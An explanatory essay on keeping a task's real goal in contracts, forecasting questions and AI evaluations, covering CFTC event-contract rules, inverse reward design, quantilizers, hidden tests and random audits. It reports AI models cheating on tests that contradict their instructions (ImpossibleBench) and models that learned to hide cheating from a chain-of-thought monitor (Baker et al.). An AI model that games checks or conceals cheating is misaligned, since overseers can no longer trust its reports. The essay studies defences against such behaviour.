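OpenAI and Microsoft solved their problems with the AGI clause by removing the goal from the contract. Someone who wants to keep the goal in a contract can act before the task starts, while the agent is working, and when the resolver decides the outcome.

### Before the task starts

The easiest step is to write clear terms. Gil recommends guidelines that tell writers to leave little room for discretion, define their terms, give examples and name an authoritative source. Metaculus gives question writers much the same advice.

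A perfectly clear question can still miss its goal. In *Systematizing Epistemics*, a post on principles for resolving forecasts, Manheim compares two questions about a US firearms bill, H.R.2280. The first is whether Democrats will pass that bill with 51 votes in the Senate. It resolves as no if Congress folds the bill into a larger one, and as yes even if the president vetoes the bill after it passes. The second is whether Congress will pass "a bill such as H.R.2280" and see it enacted. A bill that does only half of what H.R.2280 would do would cause a dispute over how to resolve the second question, but the dispute would be about something the reader cares about.

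A sentence stating the question's purpose alongside its terms helps the resolver decide ambiguous cases. The purpose also affects which source to use. Manheim suggests that "the best published estimate" may be more robust than the number from one named source, because sources shut down and better ones appear. He also warns that some fallback rules remove ambiguity but make the question worse. If a data series ends, a rule to use its last value always gives an answer, but that answer may be years out of date.

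Cut-off times need similar care because evidence of an event usually appears after the event itself. Polymarket Guide describes a market on whether a magnitude 7.0 earthquake would happen before August 2025. If the US Geological Survey had not listed the earthquake by August 7, another credible source could confirm it. After a listing, the market also had to wait 24 hours before resolving, in case the agency revised the magnitude. The Strategy contract needed a similar clause.

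Markets on US executive orders have a harsher fallback. They resolve as "no" if the order does not appear in the Federal Register by noon the next day, even if the president has signed it. This rule settles the market quickly but produces some false negatives. Even "the end of February" can be unclear. In a market that relied on the Federal Aviation Administration, somebody proposed resolving it as "no" just after midnight in New York, when Hawaii still had five hours of February left.

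### Letting AI models check the questions

Bosse and colleagues used AI agents to both write and check questions. Agents drafted 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts, and separate agents rated each one for quality, ambiguity and whether another agent could resolve it. The group kept only questions with the top rating on all three and removed duplicates, which left 1,499, about one in nine.

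The expert resolved 100 of these questions by hand and annulled three, from which the group estimates an annulment rate of about 4%. The historical rate on Metaculus is about 8%, but the difference is suggestive at best because the interval around the 4% estimate runs from 1.1% to 8.4%.

All three failures came from missing data. A government shutdown stopped one source from collecting its figures, and in the other two cases the permitted sources never published the data needed to resolve the question. An agent can check for the second problem beforehand by looking for last month's number in the source. The group's early attempts without web research were worse, and included invented sources and questions about events that had already been postponed.

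Expert forecasters rated a sample of 149 questions and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. That is about twice the estimated annulment rate, possibly because the case that would expose the flaw never arises for many flawed questions.

The resolver needs checking too. The three Gemini 3 Pro agents that did most of the resolving would not have annulled any questions. They tended to rely on search snippets without checking whether the rules allowed the source. All five annulments came from a different model, which ran only when the three disagreed.

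A less visible drawback of strict filtering is that it favours subjects that already produce tidy public records. Regulatory and policy actions were the largest topic in the final set, and few questions about whether a country is becoming less free will pass the filter.

### The US standard for listed contracts

The legal standard that a listed contract must not be readily susceptible to manipulation, mentioned with the bitcoin contracts, comes from *Core Principle 3* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. CFTC's *Economic Requirements Interpretative Statement* describes what an exchange should provide if the regulator asks for proof. For futures on a physical commodity, this includes the contract's terms and a description of the commodity's market, but a contract on the words a chief executive will say has no such market.

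Exchanges can certify their own contracts and list them without prior review, so the standard depends heavily on their judgement. They listed about five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, and about 1,600 in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026).

In March 2026, CFTC staff sent exchanges an advisory that, according to Regulatory Oversight's *CFTC Issues New Guidance for Prediction Markets* (2026), supported event contracts while restating the exchanges' duties. InGame quotes the CFTC's concern about sports contracts that depend on injuries, fights or "the action of a single individual or a small group", such as referees. Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks* reports a similar warning about bets on whether a person will say certain words or attend an event. These concerns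 fit the condition for when interference pays, because one person can change a word or a refereeing decision with very little effort or risk, whereas fixing a whole match usually takes more people and more risk.

On June 10 the CFTC proposed factors for judging contracts that involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or games. Unclear or subjective resolution criteria would count against a contract, as would a particular risk of manipulation. Contracts on the result of a sports event would fare better than contracts on an injury or a single pitch.

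CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the text of that proposal, also shows how redrafting can remove a dangerous incentive. A contract on whether Nicolás Maduro is out of office by some date would involve assassination, because killing him would make it pay. The contract would avoid this problem if it paid only for "electoral defeat, resignation, constitutional removal, negotiated departure, or natural death". The redrafted contract is safer, but its price no longer gives the chance that he will be out of office by that date, a limitation it shares with Kalshi's Khamenei market. A suspicious death would also start a dispute over whether it was "natural".

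The CFTC approved a final rule under the same title on December 4, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). The press release did not describe the rule's provisions, so the final factors may differ from those in the June proposal. Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026) reports that a separate final rule makes exchanges collect data on traders' identities. That should make it easier to catch a referee who bets on his own decisions, though not one who bets through a friend.

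### Treating the criterion as evidence about the goal

An agent can still go wrong during the task if it takes the criterion as a complete account of what its author wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposes an agent that instead treats the stated reward as evidence and infers which true rewards would have led a sensible designer to write it.

In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets. The robot then works in a place that also has lava, which she never thought about.

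1. It assumes that the designer chose the stated reward because it produced good behaviour on her test maps, *M*. If *R* is the true reward and *R̃* the stated one, the probability that she would write *R̃* is

$$P(\tilde R \mid R, M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[R(\xi) \mid \tilde R, M\right]\right)$$

where *ξ* is the path that a robot following *R̃* takes on those maps, and *β* measures how careful she is.

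2. It uses Bayes' rule to work out which true rewards are plausible:

$$P(R \mid \tilde R, M) \propto P(\tilde R \mid R, M)\,P(R)$$

3. It chooses a route that does well even under the least favourable of the plausible rewards.

In the second step, the robot separates what the designer tested from what she didn't. If grass were better than dirt, her reward would have sent the robot the wrong way on her maps, so she would probably have written a different one. The robot can therefore be confident that grass isn't better. Lava never appeared on the maps, so every possible value of lava explains her choice of reward equally well, and the robot's beliefs about lava don't change.

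Suppose the stated reward subtracts 1 for each dirt square and nothing for lava. A short route crosses four dirt squares and two lava squares, and a detour crosses ten dirt squares. A robot that takes this reward literally compares −4 with −10 and drives into the lava. A robot that considers penalties of 0, 1 and 50 per lava square equally likely expects a penalty of 17, so it scores the short route at −38 on average and −104 at worst, and takes the detour.

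In the group's simulations, robots that reasoned this way largely avoided the lava. But this result depends on the robot's initial beliefs. If it had thought that the penalty for lava might be 0, 1 or 2, the short route would have been worth −8 at worst and it would have crossed the lava. A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids unfamiliar things that are harmless or useful, such as a new bridge. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to consider the other rewards that the designer could have written and what each would have led to.

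The same reasoning applies to the library. The owner wrote "passes its test suite" with ordinary programming in mind and never considered what she would think of a contractor who deleted the tests, so her criterion is not evidence that she would accept the deletion.

### Choosing at random among good options

Jessica Taylor (2016) described a more modest method in *Quantilizers*. It needs only a base distribution of ordinary actions, such as the solutions programmers usually write, and no theory of what the designer meant. The agent ranks these actions by the criterion, keeps the top fraction *q* and picks one at random, weighted by how common each is.

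No action can then become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base distribution. For any harm *c* that is never negative, including harms nobody has thought of, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c]$$

If ordinary solutions cause 10 dollars of hidden damage on average, an agent that picks from the top tenth of them causes at most 100 dollars on average. An agent that always picks the top-scoring action has no such limit.

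In the three-output example of extremal Goodhart, the third output was rare and had the highest proxy reward but the lowest true quality.

| Rule for choosing | Chance of the third output | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 2% | 0.74 |
| Top half (*q* = 0.5) | 4% | 0.88 |
| Top tenth (*q* = 0.1) | 20% | 0.80 |
| Top 2% (*q* = 0.02) | 100% | 0.40 |

The right *q* depends on how often the base distribution produces something that only looks good, which the owner may not know.

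With a pass-or-fail test, the method limits gaming and success equally. Suppose one ordinary attempt in 1,000 passes honestly and one in 10,000 passes by cheating. An agent that samples from the top 1% will pass honestly 10% of the time, cheat 1% of the time and fail the other 89%. The ratio of honest to dishonest passes remains ten to one. The owner accepts a low rate of success in exchange for a low rate of cheating, which makes sense only if cheating does damage beyond the wasted fee.

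The bound also weakens when the agent applies the method step by step. Over ten separate choices at *q* = 0.1, a harmful sequence could become up to ten billion times as likely.

### Asking what the owner meant

An agent who isn't sure what the owner wants can also ask her. If *e* is the chance that he has misread the request, *L* the cost of acting on the wrong reading and *k* the cost of a question, he should ask when *eL > k*. Suppose the library contractor is 80% sure that "its test suite" means Monday's version. A mistake would cost $2,000 in rework and asking would cost $50 in everyone's time, so asking saves $350 on average. If he were 99% sure, the expected cost of a mistake would be only $20, so he should proceed without asking.

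Language models can look for ambiguity in a request automatically. In *ClarifyGPT*, Fangwen Mu and colleagues (2023) had a model write several programs for the same request and run them all on the same inputs. If the outputs differed, the request was probably ambiguous, so the model asked about the difference. When people answered its questions, GPT-4's success rate on a set of short Python problems rose from about 71% to 81%.

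Asking about an ambiguity works best when the agent's goal matches the owner's. It would not have helped with Choi and colleagues' gold rings, because the models had already identified what the user wanted. An owner who suspects that her agent would deliberately leave an ambiguity unresolved can have a different model look for it.

The answer should also come before anyone knows the result. On Wednesday the owner can say which test suite she meant without knowing who will gain, but by Saturday she knows which answer saves her $10,000.

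### Checks the agent has not seen

Hidden tests work because an agent cannot store answers to tests it has never seen. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini gave models programming tasks with tests that contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by ignoring the instructions. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero. It also lowered performance on the original tasks, where the tests matched the instructions, since visible tests help a programmer understand the task.

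In the earlier false-positive example, 99% of attempts were wrong and the checker accepted 5% of those, so only 17% of passes were right. If hidden tests catch four in five of the wrong programs that pass the visible tests, half of all passes are right. This is a large improvement, but the result is still poor because so few attempts were right to begin with.

Hidden tests are worse at finding rare mistakes. A set of 300 random tests has about a 5% chance of missing a bug that affects 1% of inputs, but a 97% chance of missing one that affects 0.01% of inputs.

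Hidden tests also become less reliable with repeated use. If the owner reports the hidden score after every submission, the agent can keep whatever changes raise it, and the hidden suite gradually becomes another target. The owner can slow this down by allowing few submissions, reporting a single verdict and replacing the tests from time to time. A developer who uses the stricter check as the training reward, as Helff and colleagues did with renamed trains, has the same problem and needs another check to find out what the model learned.

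A hidden test can also be unfair. If it covers a date format that the offer never mentioned, an honest contractor fails through no fault of his own. It is reasonable to hide the test's inputs, but if the requirements are hidden too, contractors have to guess what they are.

### Random audits

Careful human review catches problems that no test covers, but it costs too much to use on every job. Reviewing a random sample may be enough, because the agent does not know in advance which jobs the owner will check.

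Consider again the contractor who has a 60% chance of earning $10,000 honestly and can raise it to 95% by spending $500 on gaming the tests. If a review exposes him with probability *x* when he passes, and he then loses the reward, gaming is worth

$$0.95\,(1-x)\times 10{,}000 - 500$$

This falls below the $6,000 he expects from honest work once *x* exceeds 32%. If a reviewer spots gaming half the time, the owner has to review about 63% of accepted libraries. A $20,000 fine for anyone she catches would cut that share to 21%, but American courts often refuse to enforce a penalty far above the actual loss.

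Gaming may take an AI agent almost no effort, in which case the share of cases that must be exposed rises to 74%. But a developer who is training a model can subtract as much reward as they like. If an accepted answer earns 1 and an exposed one loses 99, gaming is worse than failing even if the developer exposes just over 1% of cases. However, a reviewer who mistakes an honest answer for gaming imposes the same penalty.

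Training a model on audit results can also make the audits less reliable. Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, penalised a model whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. With enough training, the model often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. A developer therefore needs some audits whose results never affect the reward.

### Letting purpose override the text

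Reviewers need permission to reject tricks that the rules allow. Manheim compares this to accounting, where detailed rules must be amended to ban each new trick after somebody invents it, but principles allow a reviewer to reject it the first time. A company that ends its financial year on December 18 to hide a large loss on December 23 violates the principle of honest reporting, even if no rule fixes the date. Principles require more trust in whoever applies them, as standards do compared with rules in law.

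Polymarket often appeals to a market's purpose, or "spirit". The test in its guide is how a reasonable participant would have understood the market when it opened. Under this test, a market on whether somebody ate a sandwich would exclude hot dogs, even if some definitions include them, and nobody could claim that MicroStrategy became a different company when it changed its name to Strategy.

These cases are easy, but an override helps only if the resolver uses it well. Suppose the text gives the wrong answer in 2% of cases, and a resolver who can override it corrects 80% of those, or 1.6% of all cases. If she also mistakenly overturns 1% of the right answers, she adds errors in nearly 1% of all cases, and the override clause is still worth having. If she overturns 2% of them, she adds more errors than she fixes. The text is right in most cases, so even occasional misuse adds up.

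This supports the narrower rule that Manheim defends in the discussion under his post, which is that a resolver should use intent to choose between readings only when the wording is ambiguous. A commenter objects that people disagree about what is clear, and says that one forecaster was confused by a question that had seemed completely unambiguous to the commenter and the question's author. The objection is sound, but the narrower rule still leaves a resolver with far fewer cases to argue about than a general licence to follow the spirit of the question would.

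Polymarket's guidance and rulings are less consistent. Its guide puts the written criteria first but also says that a market's clear intent prevails over a literal reading. The rules of markets on a Detroit motor race and New York's Democratic mayoral primary both allowed credible reporting to settle the result. Voters insisted on official confirmation for the race, but the primary resolved on news reports without objection. The guide also says that, until July 2025, a small group within UMA's community had a disproportionate say in how to interpret markets.

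Unpredictable rulings reduce the reward for good work as well as for gaming. Suppose another week of debugging would cost the contractor $1,800 and raise his chance of passing from 60% to 80%, which is worth $2,000 to him. If he thinks the owner will use a purpose clause to refuse one honest pass in five, the week is worth only $1,600, so he stops. An owner who benefits from refusing should therefore let somebody else decide, or allow an appeal like the layered review that Liu and colleagues propose.

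### When nobody can verify the outcome

Some questions have outcomes that can never be checked, such as whether a different design for the library would have been better. Siddarth Srinivasan, Ezra Karger and Yiling Chen (2023) designed a market for such questions in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*. Traders report probabilities one after another, and each can see the earlier reports. The market has a fixed chance of ending after each report, and the final report is used in place of the outcome.

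If a trader reported *r* and the final report is *z*, she receives a score of

$$z\log r + (1-z)\log(1-r)$$

Suppose she believes the answer is yes with probability 70%. The last trader will know what she knows and more, so the final report might be 90% or 40%. If both reason correctly from the same starting beliefs, she must expect the final report to be 70% on average, since otherwise she would already have changed her estimate. The score is linear in *z*, so her expected score is the same as if the true outcome settled the market. She therefore does best by reporting 70%.

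She could still exaggerate to cheat, because later traders read her report and might move towards it. The design limits this by paying the last few traders a flat fee, so that several people with their own information come between her report and the one that determines her score. The design relies on these traders to report honestly even though they have no stake in the answer.

The weakest part is the assumption that traders start with the same beliefs. Brown and McCormick conclude that truthful reporting depends on this assumption, and doubt that it holds in the group decisions they study. If our trader has good evidence for 90% but expects the last trader to dismiss it and say 40%, she scores best by saying 40%. Traders also need separate information, since traders who have all read the same mistaken article will agree on the mistake.

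Honesty is an equilibrium in this market, meaning that participants do best by being honest if everyone else is. It may not be the only equilibrium, because if everyone reports 50% regardless of what they know, nobody gains by reporting something else. UMA's voters face a similar problem, though they can at least check what happened.

### The library offer, rewritten

The owner originally offered a reward, here $10,000, if the library passed its test suite by Friday. With these tools, she might write the following.

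1. The library is for reading customers' dates in the 12 formats listed below, and other programmers will have to maintain it.
2. It must pass Monday's test suite on the owner's machine. The contractor can read the tests but not change them.
3. He must submit it by 5 pm London time on Friday. The owner has until the following Wednesday to run the tests, on a second machine if the first one breaks.
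4. It must also pass 300 unseen tests in the same 12 formats. He may submit twice and learns only whether it passed.
5. He can ask questions until noon on Wednesday. The owner's written answers bind them both.
6. A programmer who has never seen the code must be able to add a thirteenth format within two hours.
7. An independent reviewer examines three in four accepted libraries, chosen at random. The contractor loses the reward if his code passes by a method that plainly defeats the purpose in clause 1, and for no other reason.

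| Loophole in the first offer | Clause that closes it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Two readings of "its test suite" | 2 | One of Monday's tests may be wrong |
| Deleting or editing tests | 2 | He might break into the owner's machine |
| A broken test machine | 3 | Both machines might fail |
| Storing the expected answers | 4 | Bugs on very rare inputs |
| An honest misunderstanding | 5 | He may keep quiet about an ambiguity that helps him |
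| Code that nobody else can maintain | 6 | The next change may be much harder |
| Tricks that nobody foresaw | 7 | The reviewer may miss them, or he may talk her round |

If the agent is an AI system, the owner can instruct it to choose at random among the better solutions it would ordinarily write, and to ask before doing anything the offer does not mention, such as changing the machine's clock. These instructions would help only if training has made the system follow such instructions.

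If a review costs $300 and the maintenance trial $200, the additions cost the owner about $425 for each accepted library, besides the work of writing 300 tests. That is reasonable for a $10,000 job but far too much for a $50 one. The offer also doesn't cover security, so a library that meets every clause could still crash when somebody sends it a malicious date.

The audit rate in clause 7 was enough to deter a contractor who had a 60% chance of succeeding honestly. If the job is impossible, he has no honest payment to lose by gaming it. Suppose he finds a trick that gets past both sets of tests and the maintenance trial 95% of the time. If a reviewer checks three in four libraries and spots half the tricks, he still expects to make about $5,400 after costs. To make honesty the better deal, the owner would have to pay him more than that for an honest report that the job can't be done, or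 find a reviewer who checks every library and catches nearly every trick.
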